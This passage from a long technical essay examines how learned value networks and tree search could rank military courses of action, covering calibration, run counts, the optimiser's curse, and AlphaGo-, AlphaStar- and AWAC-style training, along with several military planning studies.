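Here f(X) is the prediction for case X and Y is the outcome. Among cases that get the same prediction, the average outcome should equal that prediction.

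To test this for a network that predicts wins, a developer plays out battles that the network never trained on, sorts the situations into groups by predicted chance of winning, and counts the wins in each group. Suppose each group contains 200 situations, all from different battles, and the results are as follows.

| Predicted wins | Simulated wins | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 6 |
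| 30% | 34% | 4 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 62% | 8 |
| 90% | 74% | 16 |

With 200 battles in a group, chance alone moves the observed share by around 3 points, so it could easily explain the 4-point gap but not the 16-point gap. This network is overconfident in both its high and low predictions. The average gap is 6.8 points, but a commander who acts only on plans with high predictions will mostly face the 16-point gap.

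The simplest correction is to replace each prediction with the share observed in its group, so that 90% becomes 74%. The order of single predictions stays the same because the corrected figures still rise with the original ones, but the order of averages can change. Suppose two enemy reactions are equally likely, and the network predicts 90% and 30% for one plan against them, and 70% and 50% for another. Both plans average 60%. After correction, the averages are 54% and 56%, so the second plan, whose predictions vary less, ranks higher.

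A calibrated network may still be unable to rank plans. A network that answers 50% for every situation is perfectly calibrated if half the battles end in victory, but it gives every plan the same score. Errors can also cancel out inside a group. If the network gives 60% to every ford crossing, and crossings succeed 80% of the time at low water and 40% at high water, a calibration test with equal numbers of each will show no error. Van der Laan and Kallus call calibration a minimal requirement, and show that recalibrating a prediction can't restore information that the original prediction lost. A developer can catch the ford problem by testing each river level separately, but only after identifying river level as a factor to test.

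Testing against final results needs complete battles, played by the policy whose value the network is supposed to predict. Data from real operations often don't provide this. For such cases van der Laan and Kallus compare each prediction with a bootstrapped target:

v(S) = E_π[R + γ v(S′) | v(S)]

R is the next reward, S′ is the next situation, and E_π is the average when the agent follows policy π. The correction groups situations by their original predictions, fits a new value to each group from the bootstrapped targets, and repeats the fitting with the updated values.

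The bootstrapped check can understate a network's error. Suppose γ is 0.95 and a network overstates every value by 20 points. The targets include the network's own estimate of the next situation, so they are too high by 0.95 × 20 = 19 points, and the check shows a gap of only 1 point. The error is therefore 1/(1 − γ) times the gap, a factor that also appears in the bound that van der Laan and Kallus prove. It is 20 here and 100 when γ is 0.99. Without discounting, the gap would be zero at every step except the last. If a simulator is available, playing battles to the end is the safer test.

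If the test battles come from the simulation, a good result shows that the network's predictions agree with the simulation. An army would need the outcomes of hundreds of real operations to test a predicted 90% chance of success against real war in the same way.

### How many runs a ranking needs

Suppose the ford plan truly wins 62% of simulated battles and the helicopter plan 58%. The software doesn't know this and has to estimate both figures by playing. After n runs of each plan, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the luck in it, is

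√[(0.62 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.42) / n] ≈ 0.69 / √n

With 100 runs each, this is about 7 points, nearly twice the true gap of 4. The helicopter plan will come out ahead about a quarter of the time.

A conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, and narrowing that margin to 4 points takes roughly 1,150 runs of each plan. With that many runs, the helicopter plan comes out ahead in only about one in forty comparisons. But the interval will exclude a tie only about half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below 4 points as above. For an 80% chance of excluding a tie, the software needs about 2,350 runs of each plan. Halving the gap to 2 points quadruples these run counts.

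The software can easily save runs by playing both plans under the same random conditions, with the same fog and enemy starting positions in each pair of runs, so that the luck partly cancels out. If the two plans' results have a correlation of 0.5, half as many runs are enough.

A value network can still rank plans wrongly, even though it scores them immediately and gives each plan the same score every time. A network trained on a different random sample of battles might have put the helicopter plan first, and the displayed 62% and 58% don't reflect that uncertainty. Training several networks and comparing their rankings gives a rough idea of how much to trust the order.

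### The optimiser's curse

Noise can put plans in the wrong order and, worse, it inflates the top score, especially when there are many candidates. If 20 plans all have a true win rate of 50% and each is scored on 100 simulated battles, the scores will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the highest will average about 59%. With 1,000 such plans, the highest will average about 66%.

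Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, named this effect. It doesn't require a biased estimate for any single plan. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality, for the mirror-image case of choosing the lowest cost, and relates it to overfitting in machine learning. For plans ranked by estimated value V̂, the inequality is

E[max V̂ᵢ] ≥ max E[V̂ᵢ]

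On average, the highest of several estimates is at least as high as the highest of their expected values. Even with only three equally good plans, the highest-rated one looks 0.85 standard deviations too good on average, according to an example that the online entry *Optimizer’s curse* quotes from Smith and Winkler. That is about 4 points for plans scored on 100 runs. This overestimate shrinks as the plans' true values move apart. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation figures from the original paper, but the pattern held.

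The same thing happens inside Q-learning. Its training target uses the highest of several uncertain estimates, so overestimates get into the training data.

Whether the inflated score matters depends on the decision. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, separates finding the best option from estimating its value, and shows that the right correction depends on which of the two the decision-maker needs. If the battalion has to attack tonight, the commander mainly needs the plans ranked correctly. If the battalion could instead wait two days for another battalion, the difference between 66% and 50% may determine whether the commander attacks or waits.

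The ranking becomes less accurate when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a sound plan has a true win rate of 60% and is run 400 times, while 20 unusual plans each have a true win rate of 50% and are run 25 times. The unusual plans' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, so the luckiest will score about 69% and will usually beat the sound plan. A value network tends to have the same problem even without any runs, because its errors are usually largest for positions unlike those in its training battles. A search through thousands of candidates will therefore favour unusual plans that the network overrates.

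The easiest remedy is to score the top plans again. The software takes the best 10 of the 1,000 equal plans and plays 2,000 new runs of each, for a total of 20,000, a fifth as many as in the first round. Luck in the first round doesn't affect the new scores. The best of the 10 will now score about 52%, and another batch of runs for that plan alone removes the remaining inflation.

Shrinkage instead pulls each score towards the average of all plans, and pulls noisy scores harder:

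adjusted score = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (score − m)

Here m is the average true value of the plans, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the score. If m = 50 and τ = 5, the odd plan with 69% from 25 runs has σ = 10, so its factor is 0.2 and its adjusted score is about 54%. The sound plan with 60% from 400 runs has σ of about 2.5, so its factor is 0.8 and its adjusted score is 58%, which ranks it above the odd plan again. If every plan has the same noise, shrinkage lowers the winner's score without changing the order.

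Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustments of this kind and describe them as "disciplined skepticism". *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that their paper and another published a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate m and τ from the scores. In the example of 1,000 equal plans, the scores scatter by 5 points, as much as noise alone would produce. The analysis would therefore estimate that τ is close to zero and pull nearly every score back to about 50%. The adjustment is less reliable if the pool mixes very different kinds of plan, because the score of a good, original plan gets pulled towards the average of plans unlike it.

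Reporting intervals also helps, if the calculation accounts for picking the best of many plans. The ordinary 95% interval for a plan that won 66 of 100 runs is 57% to 75%, which excludes the true figure of 50%. A simple correction for having compared 1,000 plans widens it to 47% to 85%. The wider interval better reflects how little 100 runs can establish about a plan chosen this way, though it may be too wide to be useful to a commander.

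None of these remedies corrects errors in the simulation itself. Suppose a plan would win 55% of battles in reality but wins 60% in the simulation. Extra runs narrow the confidence interval around 60%, which makes the wrong figure look more certain. After 100 runs the interval is roughly 50% to 70% and includes the true figure, but after 10,000 runs it is 59% to 61% and excludes it.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how large the resulting illusion can be. The researchers found 55 papers from the past decade in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, and all but two had estimated the gains with a predictive model. Many defended this by saying that the model was accurate and well calibrated, or that they had used separate data to choose decisions and to evaluate them. Bastani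 and colleagues tested such defences on a synthetic version of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the data so that no assignment could beat a random one, but the standard method still reported gains of around 60%.

Separate data failed to help because the models shared a bias. A bias that hardly shows in the historical data can become large once an optimiser moves to decisions that are rare in those data. A value network and a combat simulation seem open to the same problem, since a fresh simulation run uses the same combat rules as the run that picked the plan. The refugee result was demonstrated on artificial data, so it doesn't prove that the published gains were false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the refugee research teams produced new estimates that don't rely on a model of the outcomes, and these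 did establish gains.

Those estimates used inverse probability weighting, which armies can't easily copy. The method uses only past cases in which the actual decision matched the one the new policy would have made, and divides each outcome by the probability of that decision, so that less likely decisions count for more. It needs known probabilities, ideally from a randomised trial. Armies don't assign battalions to attack plans at random in war, although they could do so in exercises.

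### One enemy reaction or several

So far each plan has had one winning percentage, but that percentage depends on what the enemy does. Suppose the staff considers two enemy reactions and the simulation, with no noise, gives these results.

| | Expected reaction | Other reaction | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Plan B | 65% | 55% | 55% |

If p is the probability of the expected reaction, plan A wins 30 + 50p percent of the time and plan B wins 55 + 10p percent. Plan A is better only if p is above 0.625. At p = 0.7, A leads by 65% to 62%, and at p = 0.5, B leads by 60% to 55%. Few intelligence officers could defend an estimate of 70% against one of 55%, yet those two estimates rank the plans differently.

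The other reaction in the table is better for the enemy whichever plan the battalion chooses, because it lowers plan A's value from 80% to 30% and plan B's from 65% to 55%. An enemy commander who understood the battle as well as the staff does would always pick it. To rely on plan A, the staff needs a reason to think the enemy will react differently, such as a fuel shortage or a rigid doctrine.

A worst-case rule ranks each plan by its lowest figure and picks B. Minimax regret, which measures how much a plan could lose relative to the best choice for each reaction, also picks B, because B's regret is at most 15 points, compared with 25 for A. The staff don't have to estimate p to use these rules, but whoever writes the list of reactions can strongly influence the result. Adding an ambush in which A would win 10% of the time and B 5% switches the worst-case choice to A, even if the chance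 of an ambush is one in a thousand.

Other risk-sensitive rules use only the simulated results. One common measure averages the worst outcomes, say the worst 20%. In the earlier example of two positions that both had a value of 56, this gives 56 for the certain capture with 44 casualties and −40 for the gamble. But simulations produce the least data on rare disasters. With 100 runs, the average of the worst 20% is based on 20 battles.

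A value network trained against several opponents hides this choice, because it averages over them according to how often each appeared in training. If three quarters of the training battles featured the expected reaction, the network in effect uses p = 0.75 and ranks plan A higher, though nobody may have judged that probability to be right for the real enemy. The Army guide's advice to play each plan against several enemy plans also applies here, and time is less of an obstacle for software. If the software displays a table with a column for each reaction, the commander can see what the ranking depends on.

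### Learned rankings and multi-criteria methods

The decision matrix is a simple multi-criteria method. *Research Status and Development of Intelligent Optimization Methods for Mission Schemes* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways of selecting among plans and compares more elaborate multi-criteria methods with learned ones. Wang and colleagues come from a unit of the People's Liberation Army, and the lead author is also affiliated with China's Naval University of Engineering. They start from the view that manual decision-making can no longer keep up with the pace of missions, and sort the automated alternatives into analysis, learning and matching, which means finding a stored plan that fits the situation.

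Wang and colleagues compare the methods by listing their strengths, weaknesses and suitable uses. They describe learning methods as flexible, fast and able to cope with changing situations, but say these methods need a lot of data, preparation and computing power. They describe human decisions as flexible and informed by experience, but slow and affected by emotion, though mathematical analysis can make them somewhat less subjective. They also list data dependence and credibility among the shortcomings of existing automated methods, and recommend human decision-making where data are scarce or the risk is high. Most combat fits that description, so the review's case for automated selection is weaker than its opening suggests.

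Jiao, Luo and colleagues (2026) discuss multi-criteria methods more directly in *Review of intelligent recommendation methods for operational scheme*. They cite work that uses techniques such as the analytic hierarchy process, which derives weights from experts' pairwise comparisons of criteria, and TOPSIS, which ranks plans by their closeness to an ideal plan and distance from a worst one. Jiao and colleagues say such traditional methods are simple in principle and have derivations anyone can follow, but depend heavily on assumptions and expert judgement and miss how the parts of a plan affect each other. These methods suit static problems with a fixed list of plans and a full set of criteria. Learned methods suit fast-changing problems, provided that the rules of combat are clear and the data are plentiful and complete.

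Jiao and colleagues also claim that learning reduces the influence of human assumptions and subjective factors. That seems overstated, since designers choose a reward as subjectively as a staff chooses weights. Neither review supports its comparison table with a test that compares learned and multi-criteria rankings of the same plans, so the tables are best read as informed opinion.

The two approaches can also be combined. A network with separate outputs for hours, casualties and fuel could fill in the rows of the bridge matrix, and the staff could then apply the commander's weights. Changing a weight would take seconds and require no retraining, as long as the simulated troops would fight the same way under the new priorities. The predictions in each row would still need calibration, and the top plan would still rank first partly by luck.

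## Combining imitation, reinforcement learning and search

The standard way to combine a policy network and a value network is to add a search that looks ahead through possible actions and replies. The historical model is Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a professional Go player in 2015. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo used a policy network to reduce the number of moves it considered and a value network to reduce how far ahead it had to look.

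### AlphaGo's training pipeline

Training began with behavioural cloning on about 28 million positions from games between strong human players. The network predicted the human's move in 57.0% of positions it had never seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. Silver and colleagues also cloned a much simpler policy that predicted only 24.2% of moves but chose each one in 2 microseconds, 1,500 times faster than the network. AlphaGo used this fast policy to play out whole games during its search.

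The most accurate network is not always the best choice, because a slower network leaves less time for search. Averaging a larger network's output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board raised its accuracy from 55.9% to 57.0%. Without search, the averaged version won 69% of games against AlphaGo's own policy network. But averaging increased the time per position from 7 to 55 milliseconds, and when used within the search, the averaged version won only 5% of games. A military planner that used a large language model to generate every proposal would face the same trade-off between accuracy and search time.

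Next came reinforcement learning. A copy of the cloned network played games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which kept it from specialising in beating its latest version. After each game, the software adjusted the network's weights ρ for every move:

Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p_ρ(a | s) / ∂ρ

Here p_ρ(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to its move, and z is +1 if it won the game and −1 if it lost. Without z, this would be the cloning update. So the network learns to repeat moves from games it won and avoid moves from games it lost.

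In the earlier cloning example, one record of an officer choosing the ford raised the ford's score by 0.7. If an RL agent with the same probabilities tries the ford, the score rises by 0.7 after a win and falls by 0.7 after a loss, even if the crossing was sound and a later blunder lost the battle. Such errors average out only over many games. AlphaGo's network played about 1.28 million games in one day on 50 graphics processors.

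The RL policy won more than 80% of its games against the cloned one. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which simulated 100,000 games before each move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

The value network came last, and it failed at first. Silver and colleagues trained it on complete human games, using every position as an example and the final result as the target. Neighbouring positions differ by a single stone but share the same target, so the network could memorise how each game ended without learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. (Results are +1 or −1, so a network that always answered 0 would have an error of 1.)

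The fix was to take only one position from each game. The software let the cloned policy play up to a random point, made one random legal move, and let the RL policy finish the game for both sides. It kept the position just after the random move, together with the game's result. Training on 30 million such positions brought the error to 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The gap between training and test error almost disappeared, which is better evidence that the fix worked than the lower test error, because the two test sets contained different kinds of game.

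Armies are likely to run into the same overfitting problem. A log of 100 exercises with 1,000 snapshots each contains 100,000 situations but only 100 outcomes, which a network could memorise. Developers should therefore test on whole exercises kept out of the training data, since a random sample of snapshots would include near-copies of situations from training. AlphaGo's solution would also be slow, since 30 million simulated battles at a minute each would take one computer 57 years. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), which describes AlphaGo's successor, reports avoiding overfitting with less computation by training a single network to produce both the move probabilities and the value, and giving the value error a low weight.

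### How the search uses the two networks

AlphaGo chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations over many passes. A pass starts from the present situation and follows the most promising action at each step until it reaches a situation at the edge of the tree. There, the cloned policy network gives each available action a prior, meaning its probability before the search has tried it. The value network estimates the result v, and the fast policy plays the game to the end once, with result z. The program mixes the two:

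V = (1 − λ)v + λz

AlphaGo used λ = 0.5. If the value network estimates 0.4 but the played-out game ends in defeat, scored as −1, the mixed evaluation is −0.3. The program then goes back up the path and updates each action's visit count N and action value Q, which is the average of all evaluations that followed the action.

At each step of a pass, the program picks the action with the highest sum of Q and an exploration bonus u:

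u(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

P is the prior, the sum under the root counts all visits to actions in that situation, and c sets the strength of exploration. An action with a high prior gets a large bonus at first. The bonus shrinks as the program tries that action and grows slowly while it tries others, so the program eventually tries every action with a prior above zero.

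Suppose a cloned policy gives the road plan a prior of 0.6, the ford plan 0.3 and the helicopter plan 0.1. Values run from −1 for certain defeat to 1 for certain victory. For simplicity, c is 1, and evaluating a plan always returns the same value, which is 0.1 for the road, 0.4 for the ford and 0.5 for the helicopters. An unvisited plan has a Q of 0. In the first pass all scores are zero, so the program breaks the tie by choosing the road plan, which has the highest prior.

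| Pass | Visits so far (road, ford, helicopter) | Road score | Ford score | Helicopter score | Plan tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Road |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | **0.40** | 0.30 | 0.10 | Road |
| 3 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.38 | **0.42** | 0.14 | Ford |
| 4 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.45 | **0.66** | 0.17 | Ford |
| 5 | 2, 2, 0 | 0.50 | **0.60** | 0.20 | Ford |
| 6 | 2, 3, 0 | 0.55 | **0.57** | 0.22 | Ford |
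| 7 | 2, 4, 0 | **0.59** | 0.55 | 0.24 | Road |
| 25 | 7, 17, 0 | 0.47 | 0.48 | **0.49** | Helicopter |

In pass 3, the road scores 0.1 + 0.6 × √2 / 3 = 0.38 and the ford 0 + 0.3 × √2 / 1 = 0.42. The search soon shows that the experts' favourite is the weakest plan, but it takes 25 passes to try the helicopter plan, the best of the three, and 43 to give it the most visits. A staff that stopped the search after 20 passes would see the ford plan in first place, with no sign that the program had never evaluated the helicopter plan. With c set to 5, as in AlphaGo, the search first tries the helicopter plan in pass 11.

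AlphaGo then played the move with the most visits, because visit counts are less sensitive to outliers than average values are. This reduces the optimiser's curse, since a plan that scored 0.9 in its only evaluation can't be selected until further passes have confirmed the score.

In a full tree, each plan in the table would be only a first action, followed by the enemy's possible replies, the battalion's answers to those, and so on. When choosing for the enemy, the program reverses the sign of the values and uses the same rule. Most passes eventually follow the enemy's strongest reply, so a plan's value moves towards its result against that reply. In the earlier example, plan A wins 80% of battles against the expected reaction and 30% against the other, so its value would move towards 30% and the search would choose the steadier plan B. This is sensible if the enemy is capable enough to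 make its strongest reply, but too cautious if the enemy is short of fuel or poorly led.

To measure each component's contribution, Silver and colleagues removed it and rated the weakened program in a tournament with about 5 seconds per move. A 230-point lead on the rating scale corresponds to winning 79% of games.

| Version of AlphaGo | Rating |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
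| Without played-out games | 2177 |
| Without the policy network | 2077 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1517 |

Removing the played-out games lowered AlphaGo's rating more than removing the value network, even though the fast policy that played them was poor. Silver and colleagues suggest that the two evaluations complement each other, because the value network estimates the outcomes of games between strong players, while the played-out games give exact outcomes for weak players. A planning system could also combine its value network with some simulated battles run to the end. Playing games out was fast in Go, where one processor thread could play about 1,000 games a second from an empty board, but running battles to the end may be slow in a detailed combat simulation.

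The complete program won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by 5 games to 0 in a formal match in October 2015, and by 3 to 2 in informal games with less thinking time.

### Imitation for proposals, reinforcement learning for values

The RL policy was the stronger player, but AlphaGo did better when the cloned policy supplied the priors. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people pick a diverse set of promising moves, whereas RL optimises for the single best one, but they do not test this explanation separately.

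The selection rule shows why it could be right. Suppose RL has sharpened the bridge priors from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. With the evaluations from the example, the search would first try the helicopter plan after about 6,400 passes instead of 24. A sharp policy used without search loses little as long as its top-ranked plan is good, but a search guided by one spends most of its early passes on that plan even when it is the wrong choice.

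The opposite was true for the value network. AlphaGo played better with values learned from the RL policy's games than from the cloned policy's. If the cloned policy wastes a good position in a tenth of its games, a value network trained on those games will rate that position lower, even though AlphaGo would not waste it. The RL policy's games are closer to what happens when both sides play well, which is what the search needs to estimate.

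A military planner could divide the work the same way. Officers' records would supply varied proposals, which a staff needs anyway because its plans must be distinguishable, and simulated battles between strong policies would supply the values. But a battalion may fight less well than an RL policy that never gets tired or misreads an order. Values learned from such a policy could be too optimistic for plans that rely on perfect execution, and a commander might be better off with values learned from a policy that makes human mistakes. Silver and colleagues didn't face this problem in Go, because the program that chose the plan also carried it out.

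### Staying close to the experts

AlphaGo's RL policy started as a clone, but nothing in its later training kept it close to human play. DeepMind did keep AlphaStar, its *StarCraft II* program, close to human play during RL. *StarCraft II* is closer to war than Go is, because players command many units at once and can't see the whole map. In January, DeepMind (2019) reported that its first agent, trained only by imitation, beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games. A later imitation-only version ranked above 84% of human players. In October, DeepMind (2019) announced that the final version ranked above 99.8% of active players after RL in a league of agents that all started as imitators.

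*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes how the cloning preserved variety. The network learned to predict each human action from the situation alone or from the situation and z, a summary of the strategy the player followed in that game. This z is unrelated to the z in AlphaGo's formulas, which is the game result. Giving the network a different z makes it play a different human strategy. In the bridge example, one value of z might stand for "cross upstream" and another for "attack frontally", so a staff could ask for one plan of each kind.

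During RL, the developers also penalised AlphaStar for straying from the cloned policy. In simplified form, such training maximises

E[G] − β Σ_a π(a | s) log [π(a | s) / π_human(a | s)]

G is the return, and the sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the agent's policy π equals the human policy π_human, and it becomes large when the agent often does things that people rarely do. The penalty strength β sets how much extra return the agent must gain to justify a departure. For a single decision with known action values, the best policy has a simple form:

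π(a | s) ∝ π_human(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / β)

Take the bridge plans with their undiscounted returns, and use the priors from the search example as the experts' probabilities.

| | Road | Ford | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 40 | 80 | 78 |
| Expert probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Best policy, β = 20 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Best policy, β = 10 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Best policy, no penalty | 0 | 1 | 0 |

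Without the penalty, the agent drops the helicopter plan over a 2-point difference that could easily be a simulation error. With it, both good plans stay in the pool and the road plan nearly disappears. The penalty also helps in training, since an agent that acts roughly like a person reaches sensible positions to learn from. But it holds back good new ideas along with bad ones. An action with an expert probability of exactly zero stays at zero however high its return, and one that experts took once in a thousand cases needs a very large advantage to become likely.

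Advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC) combines the two kinds of learning within the training examples. Its data set contains expert demonstrations with their rewards and, later, the agent's own simulated battles. One network, the critic, learns action values from these data with bootstrapped targets. Another, the actor, is the policy, and its training maximises

E[log π_θ(a | s) · exp(A(s, a) / λ)], averaged over the situations and actions in the data

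The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better an action is than the average choice in that situation. Here λ is a temperature, not AlphaGo's mixing weight. The network learns to imitate every recorded action, but the exponential factor gives much more weight to the successful ones. If that factor were always 1, the formula would be ordinary behavioural cloning.

The formula is derived by finding the policy with the highest expected advantage within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy that produced the data. The solution multiplies the data's probabilities by exp(A / λ), as the AlphaStar-style policy above does. Weighted cloning fits the network to that solution, so the software never has to estimate the experts' own probabilities, which is difficult when the records come from many officers.

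In the bridge example, the experts' average return is 0.6 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 78 = 55.8, so the advantages are −15.8 for the road, 24.2 for the ford and 22.2 for the helicopters. With λ = 20, the weights are 0.45, 3.35 and 3.03, so one record of an officer taking the ford counts about seven times as much as one of an officer taking the road. Multiplying the weights by how often the officers chose each plan and rescaling gives 0.17, 0.64 and 0.19, the same policy as in the table for β = 20. A very large λ results in plain cloning, while a very small one copies only the actions with the highest estimated values.

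AWAC suits records of mixed quality, because it can learn from officers' mistakes instead of repeating them as often as the officers did. Training can also continue on simulated battles, and as the agent's own successes fill the data set, its policy can move away from that of the original experts. However, AWAC needs a reward for each action, which exercise logs rarely contain, while cloning needs only situations and actions. The exponential also magnifies the critic's errors. If the critic overrates the helicopter plan by 20 points, the plan's probability rises from 0.19 to 0.39. Critics are usually least reliable for actions with few examples. *AGAMOTTO* proposes using AWAC but doesn't test it.

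### The case against human data

DeepMind's own later programs offer the best argument for leaving the experts out. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only from games against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* gives its loss as

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error between the value v and the game's result z. The second is the cross-entropy used in cloning, where p is the network's move probabilities, but the examples come from the program's own tree search instead of from people. π is the share of the search's visits that each move received. The last term penalizes large weights to limit overfitting.

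In the worked search, the network's priors for the three plans were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After 43 passes, the plans had 8, 17 and 18 visits, or shares of 0.19, 0.40 and 0.42. Training moves the priors towards those shares, so the next search tries the helicopter plan much earlier and can use its passes to look deeper. That search produces better examples for the network to learn from, and the cycle repeats. This is called expert iteration because the search acts as the expert and the network as the apprentice.

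After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind then generalised it into AlphaZero, which also played chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo*. Human examples were therefore unnecessary in these games, and a learner that doesn't use them can't inherit human blind spots. This result is attractive for an army with few good records.

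But the result depends on conditions that Go, chess and shogi satisfy and war doesn't. The program needs exact rules, because every step of the search relies on knowing what position follows from a move. The original AlphaGo paper restricts its method to games with two players, full information, no chance events and directly opposed interests. In a battle, the same order can succeed or fail by luck, and no rules specify the odds. Enemy positions are also partly hidden. A search that uses the enemy reserve's true location from the simulator will find plans that work only for a commander who knows that location.

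Self-play also needs an almost unlimited supply of games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its three-day run, with 1,600 search passes before each move. If a combat simulation needed a tenth of a second for each new step, 1,600 passes would take 160 seconds for one decision in one training battle. A Go program can play against a copy of itself because both players have the same pieces and aim. At the bridge, the defender has different forces and may only want to gain time, so the developers have to train a separate enemy policy and choose its reward.

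AlphaStar, by contrast, is evidence for using human data. DeepMind built it after AlphaZero, with ample computing power and an exact copy of the game, yet still started training from human replays and penalised departures from them. The game has an enormous number of possible actions, most of them useless, so random play almost never finds a coherent strategy. Military planning has the same difficulty, and its rules are also uncertain. Learning without human data is reasonable for a small, well-modelled problem, such as allocating radars in a simulator that the army trusts. For a whole battalion's plan, however, discarding officers' records removes one of the few sources of information that doesn't come from the simulator.

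### The Swiss air-defence study

The Swiss defence procurement office armasuisse and IDSIA, an AI research institute in Lugano, tried expert iteration on a small military problem and published the results in 2021. Their project, Artificial Intelligence for Integrated Air Defense, used *Command: Modern Operations*, a commercial computer wargame of air and naval combat. The game's many possible actions combine into an unmanageable number of strategies. According to armasuisse, the team tested Monte Carlo tree search in the first year because it saves computing time by restricting the search to feasible strategies.

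The scenario set one jet against one missile battery. The researchers used no human demonstrations. Tree search chose actions in the simulated engagements, the network learned from those choices and their results, and the improved network guided the next round of search. They ran five cycles of 500 engagements, and the agent reached the maximum reward.

That makes 2,500 episodes, about 0.2% of the games that AlphaGo's policy played in its RL stage. The low number is encouraging for armies with slow simulators, and the test shows that AlphaZero's training loop can run on a commercial wargame not designed for it. However, the researchers call the scenario simple. Once an agent has reached the maximum reward, the score can't show whether another method would have done better or got there sooner. A maximum reward also means only that the agent satisfied the researchers' scoring rule in that engagement,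 against the battery as the game models it.

The main obstacle to larger scenarios is the growth in the number of joint actions. If ten units have ten options each, the search has ten billion branches at every step, too many for any prior to cover usefully.

The group's later paper, *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025), deals with this by splitting decisions between two levels of policy. Its stated aim is to identify COAs that lead to mission success in preset simulations of air combat between several aircraft of different types. Low-level policies fly the individual aircraft, and a high-level commander policy gives them broad commands. The low-level policies train first, in increasingly difficult fights, and the commander policy then learns to direct them. The commander policy chooses among a few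 commands per aircraft instead of every turn and throttle setting, so its decisions resemble the tasks in a COA.

A drawback of the split is that the commander policy learns what its aircraft can do from these particular low-level policies. If they attack badly from above, the commander will learn to avoid such attacks, although real pilots might do them well. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, another paper from the same group, adds a new three-dimensional simulation with more realistic flight. SUPSI, the university of applied sciences to which IDSIA partly belongs, reports that the paper won an international award. Both papers study simulated air combat, where physics determines much of the outcome, so their results may apply poorly to a ground battle that depends on morale, mud and civilians on the road.

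### A planner with a built-in vocabulary

People can also build their knowledge into a learning system through the language it plans in. In *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods*, Harradon, Golan and colleagues (2024) built a COA generator this way. It is neuro-symbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, such as those in a computer program. Its policies, which they call neural program policies, use a domain-specific language, a small programming language with terms for the observations and actions that matter in the problem. Deep RL then learns within that structure.

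As an illustration, three companies on the earlier map of 100 squares have a million joint moves at every step, nearly all pointless. If the language instead has five tasks for each company, such as seizing a crossing, screening the road or waiting in reserve, there are only 125 combinations, and an officer can understand any of them. Harradon and colleagues describe the reduced set of actions as learned, compact and meaningful, so developers supply the terms and the system learns how best to use them in training.

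They applied the method to standard control problems and to a version of *StarCraft II* that they extended with sea and undersea operations and new support functions. The system generated traces, or step-by-step records, of multi-domain COAs, which combine, for instance, land and naval forces. It also ran a surrogate model, a faster stand-in for the full simulation, at about 10,000 times real time. At that speed, a twelve-hour battle at the bridge would take a little over 4 seconds. The earlier comparison of the ford and helicopter plans needed roughly 1,150 runs of each, which would take under three hours in total on one machine.

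Speed, a smaller action space and readable traces help a planning staff, but none of them measures how good the plans are. A surrogate adds its own errors to those of the simulation it replaces, so the staff should replay the best few candidate plans in the full simulation.

The vocabulary has a weakness similar to that of the stored task library in CADET, the hand-coded planner from the 1990s. If the vocabulary's designers left out a term for a feint, the system can't propose the ford plan's feint along the road, however long it trains. Such a gap is at least easier to find than a blind spot in a cloned network, because an officer can read the list of terms and notice what is missing.

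## Combat simulations and the step from games to war

Every reinforcement-learning agent described so far trained in a simulation, because no army can fight 200,000 real battles to train one. A combat simulation is a computer model of fighting that calculates the results of each side's actions. Nearly all of the agent's experience comes from the simulation, so the agent learns the simulation's errors too.

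### What a learning agent needs from a simulation

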